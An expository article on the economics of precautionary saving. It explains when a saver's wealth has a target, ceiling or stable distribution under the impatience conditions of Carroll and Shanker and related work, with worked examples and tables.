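# When precautionary savers accumulate wealth without bound: the impatience conditions

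## What does it mean for a saver's wealth to have a limit?

Precautionary saving is the extra saving people do because their future income is uncertain. A worker who knew every future pay cheque in advance might still save for retirement or to earn interest, but would usually save more if their income were at risk, even if it were the same on average. This extra wealth is a reserve for bad years.

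Some savers build up a reserve equal to a moderate multiple of their income, draw on it in a bad year and rebuild it afterwards. Others never reach a point at which they have enough, and their wealth eventually exceeds any given amount. The difference depends mainly on how impatient the saver is, compared with the return on wealth and the growth of income. *Household Saving in LDCs*, a paper on less developed countries, describes a similar division among households. Patient people postpone consumption and accumulate assets, while impatient or very poor people need assets to get through years of low income.

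Making this division exact requires a model and some care with the word "bounded", which economists apply to wealth in at least four ways.

### The saver's problem

The model is the income fluctuation problem, a phrase that goes back to work by Schechtman and Escudero in 1977. At the start of each year, the saver has market resources M, which consist of the wealth left from last year, the return on it, and this year's income. She spends C and saves the rest. The gross return R is what one unit saved is worth a year later, so R = 1.04 means a return of 4%.

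Her income from sources other than wealth has a lasting part and a temporary part. The lasting part is permanent income, P, the amount she would receive in a year without temporary ups and downs. It grows on average by the factor G, with G = 1.03 meaning 3% a year. Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, write the passage from one year to the next as follows, with a prime for next year's values:

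P′ = G · ψ′ · P

M′ = R · (M − C) + ξ′ · P′

ψ′ and ξ′ are random and average one. A low ψ′ is a lasting setback, such as the loss of a trade, and a low ξ′ is a temporary one, such as a few months out of work. Many older treatments leave out G and ψ′, so income fluctuates around a fixed average.

Carroll (1992), in *The Buffer-Stock Theory of Saving*, used an American survey that follows the same households for years to estimate that each kind of shock has a standard deviation of roughly 15% a year. In 81 of 12,380 yearly observations, a household's income fell below a tenth of its own average. Based on this, he gave his model saver a 0.5% chance each year of having no income.

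The saver ranks spending plans by adding up the utility of each year's consumption, with utility n years ahead counting βⁿ times as much as utility now. The discount factor β is closer to one for a more patient saver. The utility of consuming C in a year is C^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of C when γ = 1. Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, is C^(−γ), where γ is relative risk aversion. At γ = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints* (Carroll 2001) gives the example of a person with γ = 2, who is indifferent between $66,666 for certain and a coin toss between $50,000 and $100,000. The paper's illustrative values are β = 0.96, R = 1.04, G = 1.03 and γ = 2.

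This form of utility brings a large simplification. A saver with twice the permanent income and twice the resources faces the same problem on a doubled scale, and spends twice as much. Only the ratio m = M/P matters, so m = 1.5 means that she has a year and a half of permanent income at her disposal. Writing c for C/P, the ratio moves according to

m′ = (R / (G · ψ′)) · (m − c) + ξ′

Income growth affects the ratio of wealth to permanent income as a lower return would. With Carroll's 2001 values, wealth earns 4%, but only about 1% relative to permanent income.

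What does the best plan look like? Suppose that the saver has found it, and consider spending one unit less this year. She loses the marginal utility u′(C). Next year she has R more units to spend, each worth u′(C′), and seen from today that gain is β · R · E[u′(C′)], where E stands for the expected value over everything that might happen to her income. If the gain exceeded the loss she would make the change, and the plan would not have been the best one. So the best plan satisfies

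u′(C) ≥ βR · E[u′(C′)]

This is the first-order condition, or Euler inequality. The two sides must be equal if she could also spend one unit more this year, either by running down her wealth or by borrowing. If she has spent everything and cannot borrow, the left side can be strictly larger. Violante's textbook chapter *Consumption* derives the same condition by attaching a Lagrange multiplier to the borrowing limit, which is positive only when the limit binds.

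Carroll and Shanker's saver never reaches that point, even though she is allowed to borrow. She faces some chance of a year with no income, and if she entered such a year with nothing, she would consume nothing, which gives her a utility of minus infinity when γ is above one. So she always keeps something back, and the condition holds with equality.

### Impatience and precaution

Without risk, the equality implies that consumption changes each year by the factor (βR)^(1/γ). With Carroll's 2001 values the factor is 0.9992, so the saver wants nearly flat spending while her income rises by 3% a year. She would therefore borrow against her later raises. Impatience here means this preference for spending future income early, which runs wealth down.

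Risk works in the other direction, and a saver who lives for only two years is enough to show it. The set-up is one that Violante takes from Leland and Sandmo. Let γ = 2 and R = 1, so that saving earns nothing. Next year's income is either 100 for certain, or else 50 or 150 with equal chances. The saver has resources of 100 this year, or of 500 if she also owns wealth of 400. Solving the first-order condition gives these figures:

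| β | Resources this year | Amount kept, income certain | Amount kept, income risky | Spending this year, income risky | Expected spending next year, income risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 14.8 | 85.2 | 114.8 |
| 1 | 500 | 200 | 206.0 | 294.0 | 306.0 |
| 0.9 | 100 | −2.6 | 12.7 | 87.3 | 112.7 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 192.1 | 198.4 | 301.6 | 298.4 |

In the top row, the saver does not discount the future and earns no interest, so with a certain income she saves nothing. If income is risky and she still saves nothing, her marginal utility is 1/100², or 0.0001, this year and either 1/50² or 1/150² next year, which averages 0.00022. A unit is therefore worth more than twice as much next year as it is today, because it is so valuable if income turns out to be low. She saves until the two marginal utilities are equal, which happens when she has saved 14.8.

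In the second row, a richer saver faces the same gamble of plus or minus 50, and the risk adds only 6.0 to what she keeps. A loss of 50 hardly matters to someone spending about 300. Precautionary saving is strongest when wealth is low, because a poor saver has little to draw on in a bad year.

In the lower half of the table the saver is impatient, so impatience and precaution work against each other. If her income were certain, the poorer saver would borrow 2.6. Because it is risky, she saves 12.7 and expects to spend more next year than this year. The richer saver also keeps more because of the risk, but impatience has the larger effect and she expects to spend less next year. The two effects cancel at resources of about 435, where the saver plans to spend 268 this year and expects to spend the same next year. Two years are too short for wealth to settle, but with an endless horizon a point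 like this can hold wealth in place.

Precautionary saving depends on prudence, which means that marginal utility is convex and so rises faster and faster as consumption falls. Dislike of risk is not enough by itself. With quadratic utility, marginal utility is a straight line, so its average over 50 and 150 equals its value at 100. A quadratic saver who can borrow freely therefore does not save more because of the gamble, although she dislikes it. Power utility always has convex marginal utility.

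A limit on borrowing is a separate reason for precautionary saving, even for a saver with quadratic utility. She knows that after a run of bad years she may be unable to borrow and have to cut her spending to her income. A wider spread of possible incomes makes that more likely, so she saves more now. Carroll argues in his 2001 article that, for many purposes, the two reasons are almost impossible to tell apart by observing behaviour, and that average behaviour depends mainly on how impatient people are.

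An approximation that Violante credits to Blanchard and Mankiw puts both forces in one line. With g for the growth rate of consumption,

E[g] ≈ ln(βR)/γ + ((γ + 1)/2) · E[g²]

The first term is impatience, which does not depend on wealth. With Carroll's 2001 values it is −0.08% a year. The second term is precaution, which depends on how much consumption is likely to change. If consumption typically changes by 10% in a year, precaution adds 1.5 percentage points to its expected growth. If it changes by 1%, as it might for a saver with large wealth, precaution adds only 0.015 points, too little to offset impatience. The formula assumes small changes in consumption, so it is least reliable at very low wealth. The direction of the effect is still right there, since expected consumption growth goes to infinity as resources go to zero.

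In Carroll's 2001 account, impatience makes a saver want to spend down wealth, while prudence makes them want to keep it. The precautionary motive strengthens as wealth falls, and the saver's target is the level of wealth at which the two motives balance.

### Where the idea came from

Milton Friedman explicitly discussed precautionary saving in his 1957 book on the consumption function, before the mathematics was developed, and, as Carroll's 2001 article recounts, warned against equating permanent income with average lifetime income. Economists of the 1960s and 1970s could not solve the many-year problem with uncertain earnings, so they used versions in which earnings risk had no effect on spending, which left out the precautionary motive. In 1977, Bewley brought fluctuating income back, as did Schechtman and Escudero, and economists still call models of this family Bewley models. Deaton's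 *Saving and Liquidity Constraints* (1991) studied relatively impatient consumers who cannot borrow, and found that their "assets act like a buffer stock" against bad draws of income. Carroll borrowed the term in 1992, removed the ban on borrowing and showed numerically that savers who are both impatient and prudent still aim at a target stock of wealth.

### Four kinds of limit

Carroll and Shanker define the target wealth ratio as the value of m that the saver expects to keep next year. Below it she expects m to rise, and above it she expects m to fall. The target exists if she is impatient enough relative to the growth of her income, with an allowance for lasting income shocks. Because the target is defined by expectations, good luck can raise m well above it for a time. The target limits only the ratio, so wealth itself can keep growing. If permanent income grows by 3% a year, it doubles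 about every 23 years, and so does the wealth of a saver who keeps the same ratio.

A ceiling is a fixed level of wealth, measured in purchasing power, that a saver who starts below it never crosses. Violante sketches Schechtman and Escudero's argument that a ceiling exists when βR is below one and income is independent from year to year and has a highest possible value. A very rich saver consumes so much that her absolute risk aversion, which is γ/C for power utility, is close to zero. The spread of her income then makes almost no difference to her, so expected marginal utility next year is nearly the same as marginal utility after the best income draw. Since βR is below one, the first-order condition makes marginal utility today lower than marginal utility after that draw. She therefore consumes less next year than today, even after the best draw. Because she spends more whenever she has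 more, her resources must have fallen. Above some level, then, her resources fall whatever income she draws.

A saver can have a target for m without having a ceiling on her wealth. Take βR = 1.02 and γ = 2, so that without risk she would want her consumption to grow by 1% a year. If her permanent income grows by 3%, she is still impatient relative to her income, and with lasting shocks of ordinary size m has a target. Her wealth has no ceiling, since it grows along with her income. If her income instead fluctuates around a fixed average, her wealth diverges with the same preferences and return, because βR is not below one. The familiar requirement that βR be below one is therefore a condition for wealth to have a ceiling when income does not grow. Carroll and Shanker, following Szeidl, stress that it is in general neither necessary nor sufficient for the saving problem to have a sensible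 solution.

Wealth can also have no upper limit and still settle into a stable distribution. In *The Income Fluctuation Problem and the Evolution of Wealth*, Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2019) let the return on wealth vary at random, so a long enough run of good years can raise a household's wealth above any fixed level. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the probabilities of being at each level of wealth still converge to a unique long-run pattern, whatever the household started with. One condition generalises βR < 1 by requiring the expected product of discount factors and returns over many years to shrink. They also restrict the growth of returns taken alone and require some mobility between rich and poor.

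Under some further conditions the stable distribution has a Pareto tail, meaning that the share of households with wealth above a high level w falls in proportion to w^(−α) for some positive number α. If α is 1.5, doubling the level cuts the share to about 35%, a much slower decline than in a bell curve's tail. If α were one or less, average wealth would be infinite even though the distribution was stable. The result of Ma and colleagues shows that a stable distribution doesn't require a finite range of wealth, although standard proofs rely on one and Violante's chapter treats it as a requirement.

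The remaining kind of limit applies to a population. Total wealth may grow no faster than total income even when the ratio of a typical member has no target, and Carroll and Shanker call this a balanced growth path. It is possible because lasting setbacks can raise many individual ratios without adding to total wealth. Suppose a saver has wealth of 100 and permanent income of 50, and a lasting setback cuts her income to 25. Her ratio of wealth to income rises from 2 to 4, but total wealth is unchanged, and she now accounts for a smaller share of total income. Harmenberg, whose proof Carroll and Shanker build on, weights each person by permanent income. With these weights, the distribution of m settles down under a weaker condition than an individual target needs. In one of Carroll and Shanker's numerical cases, the variance of lasting income shocks is four times its baseline value. The individual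 saver then has no target wealth ratio, but the wealth of the whole population still grows in step with its income.

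## When does an endless saving problem have a sensible solution?

A target or ceiling for wealth matters only if the saver has a best plan, and some savers with an endless future have none. Economists usually check for this by starting with a life that has a last year, in which the saver spends everything. They then work backwards one year at a time and look at what this year's spending tends to as the last year moves further away. Carroll and Shanker call the solution non-degenerate if spending tends to a positive, finite amount at every level of resources. The solution is degenerate if spending instead shrinks towards zero or grows without limit.

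### The share of wealth that a saver spends

Take a saver with no income and no risk, who lives on wealth W. From one year to the next she wants her consumption to grow by the absolute patience factor, (βR)^(1/γ). Write q for that factor divided by the return:

q = (βR)^(1/γ) / R

Suppose that she spends a share s of her wealth this year and will spend a share s′ next year. Next year's wealth is R(1 − s)W, so next year's spending is s′R(1 − s)W. The first-order condition sets this equal to (βR)^(1/γ) · sW. Rearranging gives a rule for getting from next year's share to this year's:

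1/s = 1 + q · (1/s′)

In the last year the share is 1. One year earlier 1/s is 1 + q, two years earlier it is 1 + q + q², and with n more years to come after this one

s = 1 / (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ) = (1 − q) / (1 − qⁿ⁺¹)

where the last expression applies if q is not exactly one.

The terms of the sum have a simple meaning, which comes out of the budget calculation in Johns Hopkins University's *Consumption Under Perfect Foresight and CRRA Utility*, a set of lecture notes on saving without risk. For each unit that the saver spends today, she wants to spend (βR)^(n/γ) units in year n. Money set aside today grows by Rⁿ before then, so she needs only qⁿ units now to pay for it. If q is below one, later years cost less and less, and even an endless future costs a finite multiple of this year's spending. The share then settles at

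1 − (βR)^(1/γ) / R

Return impatience means that q is below one. If q is one or more, spending in each later year uses at least as much of today's wealth as spending this year does. The sum then grows without limit as the horizon lengthens, and the share of wealth spent this year falls to zero.

With Carroll's 2001 values (β = 0.96, R = 1.04, γ = 2), q is 0.961 and the saver spends 3.92% of her wealth each year. Spending 3.85% would keep her wealth constant, so it slowly shrinks. If β is instead 0.981, so that βR is 1.02, she spends only 2.89%. Her wealth then grows forever, but she still has a best plan because q is 0.971, which is below 1. Return impatience (q < 1) is therefore a weaker condition than βR < 1 whenever the return is positive.

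### Postponing for ever

Now let γ = 0.5, R = 1.04 and β = 0.985. The absolute patience factor is (0.985 × 1.04)², or about 1.049, which is above R, and q is about 1.009. By the formula, the share of wealth spent this year is about 0.6% with 100 years left and about a millionth with 1,000 years left. Someone with $1 million would spend roughly $6,000 this year with 100 years left, and roughly one dollar with 1,000 years left.

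Suppose this saver puts one unit aside and spends it all in year n. By then it has grown to Rⁿ, so its utility, discounted to today, is βⁿ(Rⁿ)^(1−γ)/(1 − γ). Waiting one more year multiplies that utility by βR^(1−γ), which is 0.985 × √1.04, or about 1.0045. Whichever year she picks, the next one is better by almost half a percent, but if she never spends the money, she gets nothing from it. Since βR^(1−γ) equals q raised to the power γ, waiting raises utility exactly when q exceeds 1, which means return impatience fails.

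Spreading the spending out doesn't solve the problem. Suppose she spends 0.8% of her wealth every year. A plan to spend 0.4% gives less utility at first, but its running total catches up after about 320 years and then stays ahead. A plan to spend 0.2% overtakes the 0.4% plan later still, and the same happens with ever smaller rates, down towards zero. Over an endless future, each plan gives infinite total utility, so we can't rank the plans by their totals.

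Koopmans found a similar limit when he studied saving by a whole economy. In his model, published in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a planner adds up the utility of consumption per head over all future time. Koopmans tried positive, zero and negative discount rates, and zero was the lowest at which an optimal path existed. The limit for a single saver can be stricter. A discount rate of about 1.5% a year is too low for the saver in the example.

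### When return impatience can fail

Since return impatience is the same as βR^(1−γ) < 1, it can also take the form

β < R^(γ−1)

When γ is above one, the right-hand side is at least one for any R of at least one, so the condition holds for every β below one. With log utility (γ = 1), the right-hand side is one and the return drops out. A positive return sets a limit on β stricter than one only when γ is below one. The table gives the value that β must stay below.

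| γ | Limit on β at R = 1.04 | Limit on β at R = 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.040 | 1.100 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.981 | 0.953 |
| 0.1 | 0.965 | 0.918 |

A higher return loosens the limit for savers with high γ and tightens it for savers with low γ. It makes later consumption cheaper, which leaves more to spend now (the income effect), but it also makes waiting more attractive (the substitution effect). Carroll and Shanker describe return impatience as the outcome of the tension between these two effects. A saver with γ = 2 dislikes uneven consumption, so the income effect is larger for her. A saver with γ = 0.1 has nearly linear utility and cares little about when she consumes, so the substitution effect is larger.

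Savers with γ above one can still violate return impatience if their wealth loses value. At γ = 2 the condition is β < R. A saver with β = 0.99 who can save only in cash that loses 2% a year to inflation violates it, because her R is about 0.98. As her horizon lengthens, she saves more to protect her future consumption from this loss, and the share of her wealth she spends this year goes to zero here too. With an infinite horizon, however, every plan now has a total utility of minus infinity instead of plus infinity.

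### Income that is certain

Suppose next that the saver also has an income, which grows by the factor G each year without any risk. Economists call the present value of all her income human wealth. It equals

P · (1 + G/R + (G/R)² + …)

and it is finite only if G is below R, when the sum is P/(1 − G/R). With G = 1.03 and R = 1.04, human wealth is 104 times permanent income. The saver treats it like any other wealth and spends the same share of it, 3.92%. If she has no savings, she therefore spends about 4.1 times her income this year and borrows the difference.

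The Johns Hopkins notes give an example of how sensitive spending is to the interest rate. If the saver discounts at 4% a year, has γ = 2 and expects her income to grow by 2%, a fall in the interest rate from 4% to 3% raises her spending from about 2 to about 3.5 times her income. Human wealth doubles because the gap between the interest rate and income growth halves. If the interest rate falls to the growth rate of income or below, human wealth is infinite, and her spending has no upper limit because she can repay any debt out of later income.

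Carroll and Shanker prove that, with no risk and free borrowing, a non-degenerate solution exists if and only if human wealth is finite and return impatience holds. Finite human wealth prevents unlimited borrowing, and return impatience prevents consumers from postponing consumption forever.

### Income that is uncertain

Carroll and Shanker show that, for γ above one, risk weakens the conditions for a sensible solution, even though precautionary saving makes people behave more patiently. Because their saver has a small probability p of receiving no income in any given year, she always keeps something back and so never borrows. Human wealth can then be infinite without leading to infinite spending. For example, if γ = 2, β = 0.96, wealth earns 2% and income grows by 3%, a saver with certain income who can borrow freely has no sensible plan, but a saver who risks a year without income does.

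Two conditions together are enough for a non-degenerate solution. The first is finite value of autarky. Autarky here means spending exactly one's permanent income every year, and the condition is that this plan has finite total utility:

β · G^(1−γ) · E[ψ^(1−γ)] < 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which the expected utility of one year's permanent income, discounted to today, changes each year. Carroll and Shanker's baseline has γ = 2 and lasting shocks with a standard deviation of 10%, which gives a factor of 0.941. The condition fails if income shrinks too fast or lasting shocks are too large, since a saver with γ above one suffers more from a fall than she gains from an equal rise. With the other baseline values unchanged, it would fail if lognormal lasting shocks had a standard deviation above about 27% a year.

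The second condition is weak return impatience:

(pβR)^(1/γ) / R < 1

This condition differs from return impatience only in the probability p of a year without income. A saver with almost nothing will hardly need her present resources next year unless she receives no income, in which case she will have nothing else to live on. She therefore saves only for the year without income, and gives it the weight pβ instead of β. The backward recursion from the riskless case still works with this smaller weight, and the share she spends tends to 1 − (pβR)^(1/γ)/R.

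At the other extreme, income is a tiny part of a very rich saver's resources, so she spends about the same share of them as she would without risk. With p = 0.005 and the other baseline values, the poorest savers consume close to 93% of their resources and the richest close to 4%. The marginal propensity to consume has the same two limits and falls steadily as resources rise.

Weak return impatience almost never fails in practice. Carroll and Shanker calculate that with p = 0.1 and γ = 2, it would fail only if R were below about 0.096, a loss of more than 90% of wealth every year. At p = 1 the saver never has any income, and the condition becomes ordinary return impatience. As p goes to zero, behaviour approaches that of a saver who always has some income but may not borrow.

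### Why these two conditions are enough

The proof starts from the saver's value function, which gives the highest expected utility she can reach from each level of resources. Adding a year to her life turns one value function into another. If each added year shrinks the distance between successive functions by at least a fixed proportion, the functions converge, and so do the corresponding spending rules. Mathematicians call a step with this property a contraction.

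The standard version of this argument fails here for two reasons. First, when γ is above one, utility goes to minus infinity as consumption goes to zero, so the ordinary distance between two value functions can be infinite. Second, the saver must always spend more than nothing and less than everything, so the set of choices excludes its endpoints. The usual theorem that a best choice exists and varies smoothly with resources therefore doesn't apply.

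For the first problem, Carroll and Shanker use a method of Boyd's and measure distances relative to the function ζ + m^(1−γ), where ζ is a positive constant. Near zero this function diverges as fast as utility does, so the relative distance stays finite. For the second, they use their earlier result that the best share to consume each year lies between a lowest and a highest value. They can therefore restrict the choice to that range, endpoints included, without changing the answer.

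It remains to show that adding a year shrinks the weighted distance. In a year without income, next year's resources are proportional to what the saver keeps, and the term m^(1−γ) is multiplied by a number that approaches (pβR)^(1/γ)/R as the horizon lengthens. Weak return impatience means this limit is below one. In a year with income, resources have a positive minimum, so the term cannot exceed a fixed amount, which is negligible relative to ζ if ζ is large enough. The constant ζ is multiplied by β · G^(1−γ) · E[ψ^(1−γ)], which is below one under finite value of autarky. At the baseline values the two multipliers are about 0.07 and 0.94, so once the horizon is long enough, each extra year shrinks the distance by about 6%.

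The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a saver who lives on wealth alone has no income to consume in autarky, so finite value of autarky fails, but return impatience still gives her a good plan. Carroll and Shanker expect that return impatience and finite human wealth, the conditions from the riskless case, would also be enough for their proof under risk, but they leave that extension to later work.

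### If impatience fails

Finite value of autarky has a close connection with the two main kinds of impatience. Without lasting shocks, it is equivalent to

(βR)^(1/γ) < R^(1/γ) · G^(1−1/γ)

With γ above one, the right-hand side is a weighted geometric average of R and G, so it lies between them. If return impatience and growth impatience, which compares the same factor with G, both fail, the absolute patience factor is at least as large as both R and G, so it can't be below their average. Lasting shocks only make the inequality harder to satisfy. A saver with finite value of autarky therefore has at least one of the two kinds of impatience.

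If both kinds of impatience fail, the saver wants her consumption to grow faster than her wealth can earn and faster than her income can rise. The longer her horizon, the less she must consume at the start to sustain that growth. Carroll and Shanker show that for a saver who cannot borrow and faces no risk, spending tends to zero as the horizon lengthens. Risk gives her another reason to spend less, so it cannot make the limit positive. The one exception they note is when the absolute patience factor exactly equals G, in which case the riskless saver can end up consuming just her income. For γ above one and β below one, both kinds of impatience can fail only if wealth loses value and income shrinks year after year, so this case is rare.

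The case in which only return impatience fails is more surprising. It requires an absolute patience factor above R but below the average of R and G given above, so G must be larger than R. An example is the saver whose cash loses 2% a year, if her income grows by 3%. With γ = 2 and β = 0.99, her patience factor is about 0.985, which lies between R = 0.98 and G = 1.03. Her wealth alone would make her postpone spending forever, and her infinite human wealth alone would make her spend without limit. Because she cannot or will not borrow, the two effects balance at a finite level of spending.

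Her marginal propensity to consume still tends to zero as she gets richer. Solving the version of her problem without risk and without borrowing gives these figures:

| Savings, in years of income | Spending this year, in years of income | Share of resources spent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1.56 | 36% |
| 18 | 2.44 | 13% |
| 314 | 9.3 | 3.0% |
| 8,500 | 87 | 1.0% |

For a return-impatient saver, the last column would level off at a positive number. Here it keeps falling, but so slowly that the decline is visible only at unrealistically high levels of wealth.

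A marginal propensity to consume that falls to zero at the top is of some empirical interest because rich households save a larger proportion of their income than poor ones. In *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich*, Ma and Toda (2020) show that this can happen even with power utility, although power utility makes spending scale in proportion to income and wealth. They let returns and income vary at random, derive the exact limit of the marginal propensity to consume, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for it to be zero. In a calibrated model, they find that a limit of zero is empirically plausible, so with risky returns this case is less unusual than the example of cash suggests.

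### Savers with γ below one

Carroll and Shanker assume that γ is above one, and their theorem would be false without that assumption. The earlier saver, with γ = 0.5, R = 1.04 and β = 0.985, is a counterexample if her income fluctuates around a fixed average and has a 0.5% probability p of being zero. Her value of autarky is finite because β is below one, and weak return impatience holds by a huge margin because p enters it squared. Yet she has no best plan, because each further year she waits to spend her savings makes them worth 0.45% more to her.

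When γ is above one, utility falls without bound as consumption approaches zero, and the risk of a year without income restrains the saver. When γ is below one, utility instead grows without bound as consumption rises, and at high consumption income is too small to matter. Only return impatience in its original form can then stop the saver from postponing consumption indefinitely.

Fast income growth can't help either, though it does for the saver with cash. If γ is below one and return impatience fails, growth impatience can hold only if G is above R. But then βG^(1−γ) is also above one, and living on one's income already gives infinite total utility. At G = 1.06, for instance, βG^(1−γ) is 0.985 × √1.06, or about 1.014.

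*Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents across Time and Space* (2020) sets up the problem for any positive γ, with random returns and random income growth. Dividing everything by current income turns it into a problem with a constant income, a return of R/G and a discount factor of βG^(1−γ), to which the general theory of Ma, Stachurski and Toda applies. Without shocks, that theory's two main requirements are that the new discount factor be below one (finite value of autarky) and that its product with the new return be below one (growth impatience). For γ below one, these two conditions imply return impatience, because βR^(1−γ) is then a weighted geometric average of the new discount factor and that product.

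## When does a finite target for wealth relative to income exist?

A saver can have a perfectly sensible plan under which her wealth outgrows her income forever. Whether it does depends mainly on how her absolute patience factor compares with the growth of her income. Growth impatience is the condition

(βR)^(1/γ) / G < 1

The left-hand side is the growth patience factor. Without risk, the saver would want her consumption relative to her permanent income to change by this factor each year.

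With Carroll's 2001 values (β = 0.96, R = 1.04, G = 1.03, γ = 2), the growth patience factor is 0.970, so a saver who faces no risk and cannot borrow wants her consumption to fall by 3% a year relative to her income. If she starts with savings of 1.8 years of income, she spends 1.35 times her income in the first year and has nothing left after ten years. From then on she spends exactly what she earns, and would borrow if she could. Carroll and Shanker show that a saver who faces no risk and has no savings wants to borrow if and only if growth impatience holds. If it fails, she starts saving out of her income immediately, and her wealth grows faster than her income for as long as she lives.

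Without risk, a growth-impatient saver who cannot borrow ends up with no wealth. Risk gives her a reason to keep some, and the question is whether her wealth stays in proportion to her income.

### The ratio at very high wealth

Whether a finite target exists depends on what happens to m, the ratio of market resources to permanent income, when it is already very high. Suppose m is 10,000, and measure everything in units of this year's permanent income. Next year's pay hardly matters to someone this rich, so she spends almost as she would without risk, which is 3.92% of her resources and human wealth combined, or about 396. She keeps 9,604, which grows to 9,988 at a 4% return. Her permanent income meanwhile rises from 1 to 1.03, so her wealth is now 9,697 times her permanent income, and m has fallen by about 3%.

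Lasting income shocks change this calculation. Suppose her permanent income next year is 10% above or 10% below its expected level, with equal probability. After the good shock her wealth is worth 8,815 years of income, and after the bad one 10,774. The average is 9,795, so m falls by only 2% on average. Dividing by 0.9 raises the ratio by more than dividing by 1.1 lowers it, so the average of 1/ψ is 1.01 even though the average of ψ is 1.

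At very high wealth, the average of next year's m divided by this year's m therefore tends to

((βR)^(1/γ) / G) · E[1/ψ]

Strong growth impatience is the condition that this number is below one. If the condition holds, the ratio shrinks on average once it is high enough. Otherwise, a very rich saver expects her ratio to keep rising. For example, with no lasting shocks, no income growth and β = 0.981, the number is about 1.01, so the ratio rises by 1% a year at high wealth.

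This calculation relies on return impatience, under which a rich saver spends a fixed share of what she has. When return impatience fails, that share tends to zero, and m changes on average by the factor (R/G) · E[1/ψ]. Carroll and Shanker show that this factor is still less than one under strong growth impatience, because R is no larger than the absolute patience factor when return impatience fails.

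### The target and the pseudo-target

At low wealth the ratio always rises on average. Someone who enters the year with almost nothing can expect roughly a year's permanent income next year, so her m will be many times higher. If m rises on average when it is low and falls when it is high, it must stay the same on average somewhere in between. This point is the target ratio, which solves

(m − c(m)) · (R/G) · E[1/ψ] + 1 = m

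Here c(m) is what she spends, m − c(m) is what she saves, and the 1 is her expected income next year. Carroll and Shanker prove that there is a single target if strong growth impatience holds along with finite value of autarky and weak return impatience, the two conditions for a sensible solution.

The proof that there is only one target uses the marginal propensity to consume. An extra unit of resources raises a saver's spending by at least the share that the richest savers spend, so she keeps at most (βR)^(1/γ)/R of it. By next year, that amount has become at most the strong growth impatience number, which is below one, so each extra unit of m today adds less than one unit to expected m next year. Expected m next year minus m today therefore falls as m rises, so it can equal zero only once.

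The second theorem concerns the level of resources, M, instead of the ratio. The pseudo-target is the value of m at which the saver expects M to grow by exactly the factor G, which is also the expected growth of her permanent income. It solves

(m − c(m)) · (R/G) + 1 = m

This is the equation for the target without E[1/ψ]. Carroll and Shanker prove that a unique pseudo-target exists under plain growth impatience, again assuming the two conditions for a sensible solution. Expected M grows faster than G below the pseudo-target and more slowly above it. Without lasting shocks, the two targets are the same.

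Carroll and Shanker's baseline adds risk to Carroll's 2001 values. Lasting and temporary shocks each have a standard deviation of 10%, and there is a 0.5% chance of a year without income. They take β, R and γ from convention, and the income figures from Carroll's 1992 paper. The calibration gives these factors, of which all but the first must be below one for the corresponding condition to hold:

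| Factor | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute patience | (βR)^(1/γ) | 0.999 |
| Return patience | (βR)^(1/γ) / R | 0.961 |
| Growth patience | (βR)^(1/γ) / G | 0.970 |
| Strong growth patience | (βR)^(1/γ) · E[1/ψ] / G | 0.980 |

The baseline saver meets all the conditions. In Carroll and Shanker's chart of her behaviour, the target and the pseudo-target are close together, both below two years of permanent income. The target is higher because permanent shocks to income raise the expected ratio of resources to permanent income but leave the expected level of resources unchanged.

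Rearranging the two equations gives her spending at each point. She spends her permanent income plus a percentage of the wealth she brought into the year, which is 1.9% at the target and 1.0% at the pseudo-target. Both percentages are well below the 4% return because her wealth has to grow along with her income. At the target, she expects her consumption to grow slightly more slowly than her permanent income. Carroll and Shanker point out that there is no value of m at which an individual expects permanent income, resources and consumption all to grow at the same rate.

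Carroll's 2004 solo version of the paper by Carroll and Shanker used a stricter condition, which Deaton had used for savers who cannot borrow. It required βR · E[(Gψ)^(−γ)] to be below one. For γ above one, this puts more weight on bad lasting shocks than strong growth impatience does. With the baseline growth, return and shocks, it would limit β to about 0.990, while strong growth impatience allows β up to about 0.9999.

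### Larger lasting shocks

Carroll and Shanker then quadruple the variance of the lasting shocks, which raises their standard deviation from 10% to 20%. The average of 1/ψ rises from 1.010 to 1.041, and the strong growth patience factor from 0.980 to 1.010. The individual target no longer exists, because the saver expects a higher ratio next year whatever her current ratio is. The growth patience factor does not depend on the size of the shocks, so it stays at 0.970 and the pseudo-target still exists.

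Carroll and Shanker reject precaution as the explanation for this. Greater risk makes savers of modest wealth more cautious, but whether a target exists depends on what happens to m when it is very high, where precautionary saving is negligible. A saver whose wealth equals 10,000 years of income still spends just under 4% of it, whichever size of shock she faces. Her absolute patience factor is still 0.999, so the purchasing power of her wealth falls slightly each year.

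Her wealth earns 4% a year in both cases. Relative to her permanent income, its expected return is (R/G) · E[1/ψ] − 1, which rises from 2.0% to 5.1% a year when the shocks are larger.

The average ratio can rise even if the typical saver's ratio falls. At high wealth, m changes by a factor of 0.970/ψ each year. With the larger shocks and a lognormal distribution, the expected value of that factor is 1.010, but the average of its logarithm is −0.010. Over 100 years, a very rich saver's expected ratio rises to 2.6 times its starting value, while the median falls to 0.35 times that value. The whole increase in the mean comes from the few savers whose permanent income falls repeatedly, and their ratios rise mostly because of that fall in income.

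### A whole population of savers

Economists often care more about the distribution of m in a large population than about one saver's expectation. Szeidl found the condition for that distribution to settle down in the long run, whatever it was at the start. As Harmenberg (2021), in *Aggregating Heterogeneous-Agent Models with Permanent Income Shocks*, restates it, Szeidl's condition is equivalent to

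log[(βR)^(1/γ) / G] < E[log ψ]

If the inequality goes the other way, no such stable distribution exists. Logarithms appear because m at high wealth is the product of many yearly factors, and the typical size of a long product depends on the average of the factors' logarithms. The condition therefore requires the typical very rich saver's ratio to fall. It is weaker than strong growth impatience, which requires the expected ratio to fall, and stronger than plain growth impatience.

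In Carroll and Shanker's case with quadrupled variance, Szeidl's condition holds because log 0.970 (−0.030) is below the average of log ψ (−0.020). The population's ratios therefore settle into a stable distribution even though no saver has a target. The average ratio in that distribution can't be finite. Every saver expects a higher ratio next year, so a finite average would rise every year, but the average of a stable distribution stays constant.

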